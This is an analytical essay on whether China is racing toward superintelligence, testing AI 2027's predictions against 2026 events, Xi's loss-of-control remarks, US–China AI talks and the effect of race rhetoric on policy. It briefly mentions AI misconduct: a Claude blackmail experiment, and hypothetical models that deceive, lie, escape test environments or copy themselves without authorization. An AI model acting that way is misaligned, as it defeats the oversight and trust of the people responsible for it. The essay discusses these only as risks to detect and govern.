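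China's chip purchases help to separate the two explanations. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports remarks that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, made in November 2026. He said that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips it can buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own supply. A government that expected superintelligence within two or three years would presumably buy every H200 it could get, so a government that passes them up to help its own chip industry seems to be planning for the 2030s. But Beijing may also distrust American hardware, and Chinese companies still want computing power. They have been renting advanced chips in foreign datacenters, a practice that the US Commerce Department moved to restrict in the same week as Bessent's remarks.

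China's support for open models is also hard to reconcile with the idea that it is racing. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot publish their models' weights, and Xi called for encouraging open source in July 2026. Governments don't usually let companies give away what they regard as a decisive weapon. But nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, so the policy also suggests that Chinese leaders aren't very worried about losing control of current models.

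Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke are probably right about the state, but less clearly right about the companies. Much of the Transformer piece is based on a forthcoming paper its writer co-wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so the two articles aren't independent. A secret programme is possible, but it would need a great many chips, which China doesn't seem to have.

### What AI 2027 predicted for 2026

*AI 2027* makes several claims about China in 2026 that readers can now check. In the scenario, the General Secretary nationalises AI research and has companies pool their work. China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power, and the state builds a huge datacenter at the Tianwan nuclear plant and sends most new chips there.

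The story's figure of 12% for China's share of AI compute looks about right, since it falls between two estimates that *China's AI compute centers* (Tao 2025), a consultant's overview from November 2025, cites. The research group Epoch AI put the American share at about 70% and the Chinese share at roughly 15%. RAND thought the American advantage in high-performance clusters might be as much as tenfold, which would leave China with about 7% if America has 70%.

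China's share could well shrink. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds them data, and Huawei is short of it. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2028, and to get nine times as much computing power out of each gigabyte. Together, those advantages would give Nvidia about a hundred times Huawei's output. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. China has other sources of chips, but they would find it difficult to fill so large a gap while export controls last. China's share also falls in the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, to 10% by August 2027.

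The story's giant datacenter seems less accurate. Huawei has its own at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, far inland from Tianwan. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), it has computing power equal to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, uses 170 megawatts for its computing equipment and cost $6.4 billion. Epoch AI projects that it will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028, using about twice as much power. Huawei owns the chips, so the site is not a pooled national one like the story's.

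In the story, the Tianwan site has enough power by the end of 2026 for the world's largest cluster. Epoch AI estimates capacity partly from satellite images and cooling equipment, and cooling on that scale would be hard to hide.

China hasn't nationalised or merged its AI companies either. Transformer found no concerted government move to centralise computing power, which it calls a necessary condition for a serious state AGI effort. Policy seems to have moved in the opposite direction. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke point to an April 2025 law that promised private companies stronger protection, and in July 2026 Xi was still describing an AI industry in which many kinds of company would thrive together under an "effective market" and an active government. The state can still put pressure on all of these companies, as Remler showed.

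Kokotajlo and colleagues did well at extrapolating computing power, but badly at predicting when the General Secretary would change his mind, which they had to invent because they couldn't infer it from that trend. His decision matters to the plot because without it DeepCent never gets close enough to OpenBrain to make Washington afraid of slowing down. The prediction could still turn out to be early rather than wrong. If Xi pooled the country's chips in 2027, he would be acting about a year later than in the story, well within the margin of error that Kokotajlo and colleagues allow themselves.

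### Do the leaders talk about losing control?

Chinese leaders were speaking publicly about AI risks before *AI 2027* came out. At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to a car whose driver can't safely accelerate without working brakes. He was mainly concerned about disorderly competition between countries, so his speech was partly a complaint about American policy. That April, Xi told a Politburo study session that AI brought unprecedented risks, and called for systems to monitor the technology, give early warning and respond to emergencies. The official summary did not list the risks. In September 2025, Chinese standards officials issued version 2.0 of the country's AI Safety Governance Framework, which makes preventing loss of control one of its principles. This is closer to the kind of risk the scenarios describe than either speech was, but the framework is non-binding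 guidance.

Xi went further in July 2026, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He asked, "How to get along with thinking machines?" (official English version, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026). He also said that the faster AI develops, the more promptly governments must improve their measures to "prevent loss of control" (防范失控 in the Chinese text, *习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话*, 2026).

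Xi uses "risk" to mean several things. In the speech's main passage on safety, he asks countries to take seriously both "inherent" risks, which come from the technology itself, and "derived" ones, which come from its use. He wants them to prevent misuse and ensure that AI always stays under human control. In the next sentence he objects to governments that stretch the idea of national security and put their own security above other countries'. He names nobody, but American chip controls are the obvious target. A Chinese official could therefore quote the passage to support testing models for deception, policing fraudsters or lifting export controls.

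Chinese speakers also use 失控 for everyday things such as skidding cars and runaway prices. When Xi says that humans must control AI, he may partly mean that his party must. But the plain meaning of the sentence is that AI itself could stop obeying people, and nothing in the speech suggests that Xi thinks this is absurd.

Safety was the second of his four proposals, after seizing a rare historic opportunity for growth. He likened AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. That is a fair summary of Chinese policy, but it leaves open which matters more when the two conflict. None of the new commitments he announced would help anyone control a dangerous model. They were 5,000 training places for people from developing countries, centres for applying AI with groups such as ASEAN and the African Union, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries.

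Xi repeated the point to Donald Trump twice that autumn. At the White House in September, he said that the two leading AI powers had a responsibility to keep the technology under human control, according to Moneycontrol's *‘AI इंसानों के कंट्रोल में रहे’* (2026). In Shenzhen on 19 November, he said that they should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), a report by the official Xinhua news agency. The report has one sentence on AI, after Taiwan, trade, drugs, the return of illegal migrants and telephone fraud.

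The scenarios got the timing wrong. In *AI 2027*, nobody in Beijing raises misalignment in 2026, and the General Secretary is first described as scared of it in November 2027. Sixteen months before that date, the real General Secretary was publicly telling governments to prevent loss of control. He has therefore heard the case for concern, but he may not believe it, he may believe it and have decided that the growth is worth the risk, or he may feel trapped. Nothing he has said shows which of these is true.

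### Would they negotiate?

The United States and China held their first official dialogue on AI under their current arrangement in September 2026, as part of their eighth round of economic and trade consultations. China's Commerce Ministry announced it on 24 September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The setting has advantages, since the trade negotiators are senior and already meet regularly. But it also means that the control of AI is discussed alongside tariffs, and either government might be tempted to trade one for the other.

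Xi was in Washington on a state visit the same week. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin of 26 September, reported that the two governments had agreed to continue the dialogue, with the next round in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents. Xinhua described the subject of the talks as the risks and benefits of AI. The White House called them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

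The name could mislead anyone looking for evidence that Beijing expects superintelligence. Trump's officials use "super intelligence" for AI in general, and the White House said both leaders had agreed on the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In Yang and Wang's report from Shenzhen, however, only Trump uses it, while Xi says "artificial intelligence", as he had in July.

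In a speech on 10 November about what Washington wanted, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and keep human judgment in command, and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. Both positions appear in ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

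*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* gives a Chinese view of the agenda. It was posted by Yuyuan Tantian, a Chinese state-media account that had spoken to people involved in the talks. Someone close to the Chinese negotiators told the account that time had been very short in September and that the details would have to wait for November. The post suggests that the two countries first decide what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour amount to serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen to a country that doesn't report. Its examples are models that go out of control or escape, the same danger that Kokotajlo and colleagues write about. The post doesn't bind the government, but state media would be unlikely to publish one that embarrassed it.

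Little of this was in place by the end of November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements had not specified who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert. On 24 November, a commentary in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as scheduled for that month and proposed that it cover what developers must do before releasing a system. No report of a separate round had appeared by early December, though the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen may have taken its place.

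Bessent told CNBC, in comments reported by AsiaOne, that Trump and Xi agreed at that meeting that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not conduct major military action on its own. The agreement he described goes further than Xi's November 2024 statement with President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the Chinese report of the meeting doesn't mention it, and neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. It also covers only military use of AI, so an AI company could comply with it and still lose control of a model in its own datacenter.

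On the same day, Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that America opposed global regulation that might stifle AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported both leaders' positions and noted that China's account described no specific safety mechanism. The contrast resembles that in *AI 2027*, where Beijing asks for limits and Washington declines, but Xi has asked for much less than the fictional General Secretary did. Xi has proposed coordination, and nobody at these meetings is known to have proposed a pause, inspections or a cap on chips.

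The talks do not test Aschenbrenner's claim that the incentive to cheat would be too strong for a treaty to hold, because a hotline gives nobody a comparable incentive. They do count against a cruder view, common among readers of race scenarios, that Beijing would refuse to discuss the danger at all.

### Cheap talk or real concern?

A sceptic can accept all these statements and still think that Beijing doesn't care much about catastrophic AI risk. China gives up nothing by calling for human control, and doing so pleases developing countries and makes America look irresponsible. A country that is behind in AI would also want its rival to accept limits, even if it weren't worried about misalignment.

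The history of China's AI safety body gives the sceptic some support. In February 2025 a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) as a counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Singer and colleagues, who drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and Party documents, found that it mainly represents China abroad. Unlike those institutes, it doesn't test frontier models itself, although some of its members do. It imposes no binding safety requirements on Chinese companies. Singer and colleagues think the Party may support CnAISDA largely because the Party wants a place in international discussions, and that the government's immediate priority is growth.

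They also found well-connected people in it who seem genuinely worried about catastrophe. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science; and Xue Lan, who advises the State Council, China's cabinet. As Aschenbrenner expected, they aren't in charge, but leaders listen to some of them. Singer and colleagues took a speech by Xi as a sign that the group might be influencing the leadership.

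Ding at Davos and Xi in Shanghai were addressing foreigners, and diplomacy explains most of what they said. It explains less of what Xi told the Politburo in April 2025, because he was speaking to the people who run the country, and Chinese officials study such remarks for instructions. The Party published a summary, so it also had outsiders in mind, but it had better occasions if it only wanted to impress them.

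In June 2025 Singer and colleagues proposed an early test of whether Chinese leaders' concern went beyond talk: how seriously top leaders engaged with frontier safety at that July's World AI Conference, and whether concrete commitments followed. Premier Li Qiang announced an action plan there that called for AI to be safe, reliable and controllable. Xi attended in person a year later and spoke of preventing loss of control. The leaders have therefore engaged more than a sceptic would have predicted, but their record on commitments is about as poor as a sceptic would have expected. Washington has hardly set them an example, since the US president rejects global rules and has been reluctant to add domestic ones.

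A rough calculation shows how little the speeches should change anyone's mind. An observer might think there is a 30% chance that China's leaders are seriously worried about losing control of AI. Worried leaders would almost certainly make speeches like Xi's (say, a 95% chance), but leaders of a trailing country who weren't worried probably would too (say, 80%). By Bayes' rule, hearing the speeches raises the observer's estimate from 30% to only about 34%. If Beijing instead delayed a leading company's best model for three months because it had failed a test for deception, and worried leaders had a 40% chance of doing this and unworried ones 5%, the estimate should rise from 30% to about 77%. The numbers are invented, but the delay would still be stronger evidence than the speeches under most reasonable alternatives.

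To show concern about catastrophic risk, Beijing would have to make a sacrifice that an unworried government would not make, such as delaying its own best model or refusing to let companies publish the weights of their most capable ones. Tightening its existing rules, which make companies register AI products and pass a security assessment, would not be evidence of concern, because it could well do that for the sake of censorship. Signing a treaty that limited both countries would also prove little while China is behind.

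A trapped leader might do neither of these. He could be very frightened and still refuse to hold back a model for three months while the Americans continued, so refusing wouldn't prove he was indifferent. The most useful signs to watch for are therefore precautions that barely slow development. Beijing could order companies to test models for deception and escape before their own engineers rely on them, not only before the public does. It could also give inspectors the right to see the results, or protect engineers who report that a model has lied. A trapped government would want all of these precautions because they lower the risk without giving up the race, while an unworried one would have little reason to take them.

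The incident channel could provide another test, if the two countries ever finish building it. A Chinese company may eventually find that one of its models has escaped a test environment or copied itself to a server without authorization. Reporting this to Washington would embarrass the company and reveal something about the model's abilities. A government that wanted the channel mainly for show would not report the incident, but a government might also fail to report it because the company had been afraid to tell officials.

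## Do the portrayals affect policy in Washington and Beijing?

An inaccurate portrayal of Chinese leaders could become accurate if American officials acted on it. Several critics of the race scenarios worry about this at least as much as about the inaccuracy itself. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Americans come to believe that China is racing to superintelligence.
2. Washington relaxes safety rules at home and restricts what China can buy.
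3. Beijing concludes that the United States wants permanent dominance.
4. Beijing starts a crash programme of its own and stops listening to American warnings about misalignment.
5. Americans treat the Chinese programme as proof that they were right all along.

A mistake of this kind would be hard to notice afterwards, because if Washington declared a race and China joined in, most Americans would think the hawks had made a good forecast. To use invented numbers, suppose there is a 20% chance that China mounts an all-out effort if Washington shows restraint and a 50% chance if Washington declares a race, and that declaring a race never discourages China. If Washington then declares a race and China joins in, there is a 60% chance that China would have stayed out had Washington shown restraint.

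### A "dangerous fiction"

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the article in The Wire China, makes the argument in his essay "The Most Dangerous Fiction". In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he says the story of a US–China race for global dominance began as a fiction and in important ways still is one. "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win," he writes, adding that the stronger versions of the story circulate almost entirely in the West. He thinks the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies, and that many people who invoke China stand to gain from investments or lighter regulation. Transformer also reports his warning that the story could become self-fulfilling.

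Rendall and colleagues also think China may feel compelled to race if the story becomes widely accepted. They suspect that some of the story's promoters believe it, while others deliberately exaggerate the threat. A financial motive is a good reason to check someone's claims about China, but it doesn't make them false. Aschenbrenner's investment firm, which Transformer says now manages more than $1.5 billion, would profit from an AI boom whether or not China was racing.

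The essay *Against Aschenbrenner* explains why expecting a race might make Washington less careful. It borrows the idea of securitisation from international relations, in which people persuade an audience that something threatens its survival, and the audience then accepts measures it would normally reject. For example, nobody expects a country to bomb a coal plant across the border that kills ten of its people a year, but bombing a launch site seems a plausible response to a missile that kills five. The essay objects in particular to national securitisation, which treats AI chiefly as a matter of one nation's survival. It counts 31 uses of "national security" in *Situational Awareness* and six of "humanity", and accuses Aschenbrenner of helping to create the dangerous world he describes.

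The historical evidence for this comes from a 2023 doctoral thesis by Nathan Sears, which examined ten attempts to make governments treat a danger as a threat to all of humanity. Where the attempts failed, the great powers had put national survival first, as they did over the control of atomic energy in the 1940s. But governments did agree to ban biological weapons, despite their obvious military uses. The Soviet Union then secretly broke that agreement, so the case gives some support to both Aschenbrenner and his critics.

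When Patel asked Aschenbrenner whether his essay, *Situational Awareness*, might itself wake Beijing up, Aschenbrenner hoped that more Americans than Chinese would read it. Richard Hanania, a political writer, thinks this misses the danger. He worries that if American policymakers absorb the essay, Chinese officials will notice how Washington thinks about AI and start to think the same way, even if Xi Jinping never reads it.

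Hanania argues that officials often ask what people in their position normally do, rather than what would best serve their country's goals. He notes that Western alarm about overpopulation inspired China's one-child policy. He also recalls predictions that China would use genetic engineering to breed smarter citizens. Instead, China sent He Jiankui to prison for three years after he produced the first gene-edited baby and Western ethicists protested. Hanania thinks China didn't treat genetics as a national security matter because no other government was doing so.

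If Hanania is right that China copies America, it should be racing by now, because American politicians have talked about an AI race for years. But China has no visible crash programme, perhaps because it lacks the chips or because imitation takes longer than this. Still, evidence that China isn't racing weakens the critics' claim that American talk makes it race. Imitation could also lead China to slow down. Hanania thinks it might well agree to do so if the United States decided that slowing down was best.

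### Did the scenarios influence Washington?

Concern about China shaped American AI policy long before these scenarios came out. Transformer traces the fear of losing an AI race to China's national AI plan of 2017. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. In 2021 a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, who later co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, recommended a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, officials who had worried about the misuse of AI in general came to focus on China. They introduced sweeping export controls in October 2022, twenty months before Aschenbrenner published his essay.

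An official may therefore sound like Aschenbrenner without having read him. The congressional commission proposed its Manhattan Project for AGI five months after *Situational Awareness* predicted a government AGI project, but the Manhattan Project comparison predates both. Transformer cites a New Yorker report that Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that it was just a sales pitch.

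The commission's 793-page report mentions AGI only where it recommends an American programme, and it offers no evidence that China has one. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner, nevertheless told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI". He has since become an under secretary of state, so at least one person who holds this view of China, wherever he got it, has real influence.

Vice President Vance is the clearest case of a senior official who read one of the scenarios, *AI 2027*. In a May 2025 New York Times interview, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, Ross Douthat asked him whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. American officials in *AI 2027* reason similarly. In a passage quoted in Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, they believe they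 must keep developing AI or lose to China. Vance may have worried about China before he read the scenario, or he may have picked up the worry from it and forgotten that China offers a pause in the story. Either way, he treated loss of control as something that might justify a pause.

A month later the subject came up repeatedly at *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), a hearing of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, said China was making "an all-out push to dominate AGI", according to Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race*. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Congress Asks Better Questions* covers the rest of the hearing member by member. Ritchie Torres expected the first country to reach superintelligence to become the century's superpower. Thomas Mahnken, a defence analyst, testified that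 too much emphasis on safety could slow America down and that nobody in China was having a similar conversation.

Mahnken's testimony shows how a mistaken portrayal could weaken American caution. By then, Xi had warned the Politburo about AI's risks, and China had its own AI safety association. A member of Congress who didn't know this could reasonably have concluded that safety rules were a sacrifice only the United States was making.

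Despite the talk of a race, politicians and witnesses also raised the danger of losing control of AI. Krishnamoorthi himself was drafting a bill that would require AGI to be aligned with human values. Seth Moulton wanted an international agreement like the Geneva Conventions. Mark Beall (2025), another witness, told the committee that America was in two races with China, one an ordinary contest for commercial and military advantage. According to Mowshowitz, he described the other as a race to superintelligence, and he suggested a narrow dialogue with China about its risks. Neal Dunn's worries came from Anthropic's published experiments, including one in which its model Claude attempted blackmail. Laboratory results like these may do more than any scenario to make politicians think about misalignment.

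AI companies and their investors have invoked China most directly to argue against regulation. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a Californian safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice to the Trump administration and cited it in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules. Lawfare reports that advertisements in 2025 for a moratorium on state AI laws said that "we can't let China get the upper hand". Congress still dropped the moratorium from its budget bill that summer. These campaigns didn't need a scenario about superintelligence, since Zuckerberg had made a similar argument in 2018.

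Several of Trump's advisers reject the scenarios' main premise. Sriram Krishnan has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and David Sacks has defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. This is one reason the administration has allowed Nvidia to sell more advanced chips to China, the opposite of what Aschenbrenner recommended. Rendall and colleagues take this loosening of export controls as a sign that Washington hasn't been racing consistently. It also complicates the self-fulfilling argument, according to which a government that fears China would tighten its controls.

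China came up again in 2026, when prominent people in the industry called for slower AI development. "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Trump declared in September, adding that America was ahead of China and would stay ahead. Earlier in the year, Senator Bernie Sanders had joined two Chinese scientists on a panel to call for international cooperation on AI. Conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to safety was letting another country set the global standard. Bessent has since spoken for the administration on its AI talks with Beijing, which suggests that race rhetoric commits politicians to less than the critics fear.

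### Racial assumptions

McInerney's *Yellow Techno-Peril* (2024) suggests why many American readers find a sinister portrayal of Beijing plausible without much evidence. McInerney analysed the language of American coverage of the "AI arms race" from 2022 and 2023. She argues that it often presents a clash between two incompatible civilisations, which makes cooperation look hopeless. She says it also revives stereotypes of Asian people as devious and brutal, and the American panic of the 1980s about Japanese industry. Povolny's *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense* (2025) makes a similar complaint about reactions to DeepSeek's R1, including a Palantir executive's statement that "we are at war with China."

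McInerney finished collecting her material before any of the scenarios came out, so her criticism may fit some of them better than others. A useful test of whether it fits is whether the writer would expect Americans in the same position to behave the same way. *Situational Awareness*, *AI 2027* and *Superintelligence Strategy* largely pass this test, but claims of Chinese carelessness based only on the Party's character do worse.

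Her other concern, which applies even to writers who pass the test, is that American fear of China has often harmed people of Chinese descent in the United States. She gives the example of the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme that looked for Chinese spies in research institutions from 2018 to 2022. The scenarios recommend much tighter security against espionage. That advice is reasonable, since Chinese spying is real, but a nervous company could easily carry it out by distrusting its Chinese employees. Krishnamoorthi told the June hearing that 70% of America's AI researchers were born or educated abroad, so such distrust could seriously damage American AI.

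### Reception in China

*Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* examined nine items from the first few days after AI 2027 came out in April 2025. They were an article carried by two mainstream news sites, a forum thread, two videos and five posts on blogs and other platforms. Most had tiny audiences. The only full translation had 105 views, and the most faithful summary, which its writer labelled science fiction, had 24. The exception was the forum thread, on the question-and-answer site Zhihu, which had more than 155,000 views.

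Many of the items left out the parts about China. The mainstream article, which ran on Sina Finance and The Paper, left the Chinese theft, DeepCent and the race out of its timeline. It kept the warning that by December 2027 humans would have only a few months left to control their future, but didn't present America as a danger. One video skipped the slowdown ending's protests against the Party. Another reproduced the first 46 minutes of Patel's three-hour interview with Kokotajlo and Alexander, stopping before the sections on China and misalignment. The study suggests this was an editorial choice, but the uploader may just have lost interest.

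Outsiders can't tell whether writers, editors or officials made these cuts. The *AI 2027* website, including its account of a coup, stayed accessible in China without special software, so the censors evidently weren't very worried. The study suggests watching for more consistent blocking of such forecasts or an official line about AGI, either of which might follow if Beijing came to see AGI as a matter of national security. The indicator is clever but ambiguous, because censors pay most attention to material that could mobilise large numbers of people, and hardly anyone was reading these forecasts.

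On Zhihu, where people wrote more freely, many objected to the portrayal of China as the antagonist. One commenter, who claimed that 28% of OpenAI's staff were Chinese immigrants, asked why former OpenAI employees hated China. Others suspected that the story was meant to influence American policy. A few said that Beijing should take Taiwan or be tougher on the United States. These last comments fit the self-fulfilling argument, but the people who wrote them don't make policy and may have been hawkish already.

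Later Chinese reactions are mostly to Washington's actions. In July 2025, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at a meeting in Shanghai when the White House released its AI Action Plan, which opens by announcing a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said the plan made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one remark at one meeting, but it is the most direct evidence for the self-fulfilling-prophecy argument. If the remark is typical, American rhetoric is weakening the real counterparts of the safetyists who frighten the General Secretary in *AI 2027*.

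American measures have also cut some channels that might carry a warning. The Wire China reports that the international network of AI safety institutes excluded Chinese institutions and that Washington put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on a trade blacklist. China has told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States, according to a Reuters report listed in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*.

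Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes American controls and China's responses as a snowball effect, and warns that a cornered China will look for leverage, perhaps over Taiwan. So far, Beijing has mostly responded to the controls by building up its own chip industry. That response is slow, and it doesn't require anyone in Beijing to believe in superintelligence.

### Would China race anyway?

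*Counter-considerations on AI arms races* reports a common objection, that China would race whatever America did. If so, an American crash programme would not provoke China, and diplomacy would waste time. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) assumes that the two superpowers are in a "barely controlled" race and finds little sign of an arms control agreement. The disagreement is partly about the word "race", since Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts that the two countries compete in AI. Ordinary competition is old and would continue without the scenarios, but it doesn't follow that China would start a crash programme unprovoked.

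A more careful defender could say that governments should plan for a hostile rival even if they think one unlikely. The invented figures from earlier give a rough idea of when this makes sense. In that example, declaring a race raises the chance of an all-out Chinese effort from 20% to 50%, so it reduces the expected harm only if the head start would remove more than 60% of the harm that such an effort would do. The threshold would be higher if the calculation included the risk from any safety tests that the Americans skip during the race.

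Quieter precautions don't have to meet such a high standard. Hanania recommends that AI companies quietly improve their security, which would protect them from Chinese spies and give Beijing little reason for alarm. Export controls are harder to judge because they slow Chinese AI but are far more provocative.

A head start might not be worth much, either. Lawfare argues that knowledge about AI leaks so quickly that a country that races ahead often speeds up its competitors. Gwern, in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, grants that America could probably beat a China that wasn't racing, but asks what America would do next. If it stood by while China caught up a year or two later, it would have gained very little by starting a race. Aschenbrenner proposes using the lead to bargain, but most people who call for a race don't say what they would do with a lead.

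Kokotajlo and colleagues can fairly add that their story is an argument against racing. Nearly everyone dies in the ending where the President turns down China's offer of a pause. Readers of the article on Sina Finance and The Paper wouldn't have learned of that offer.
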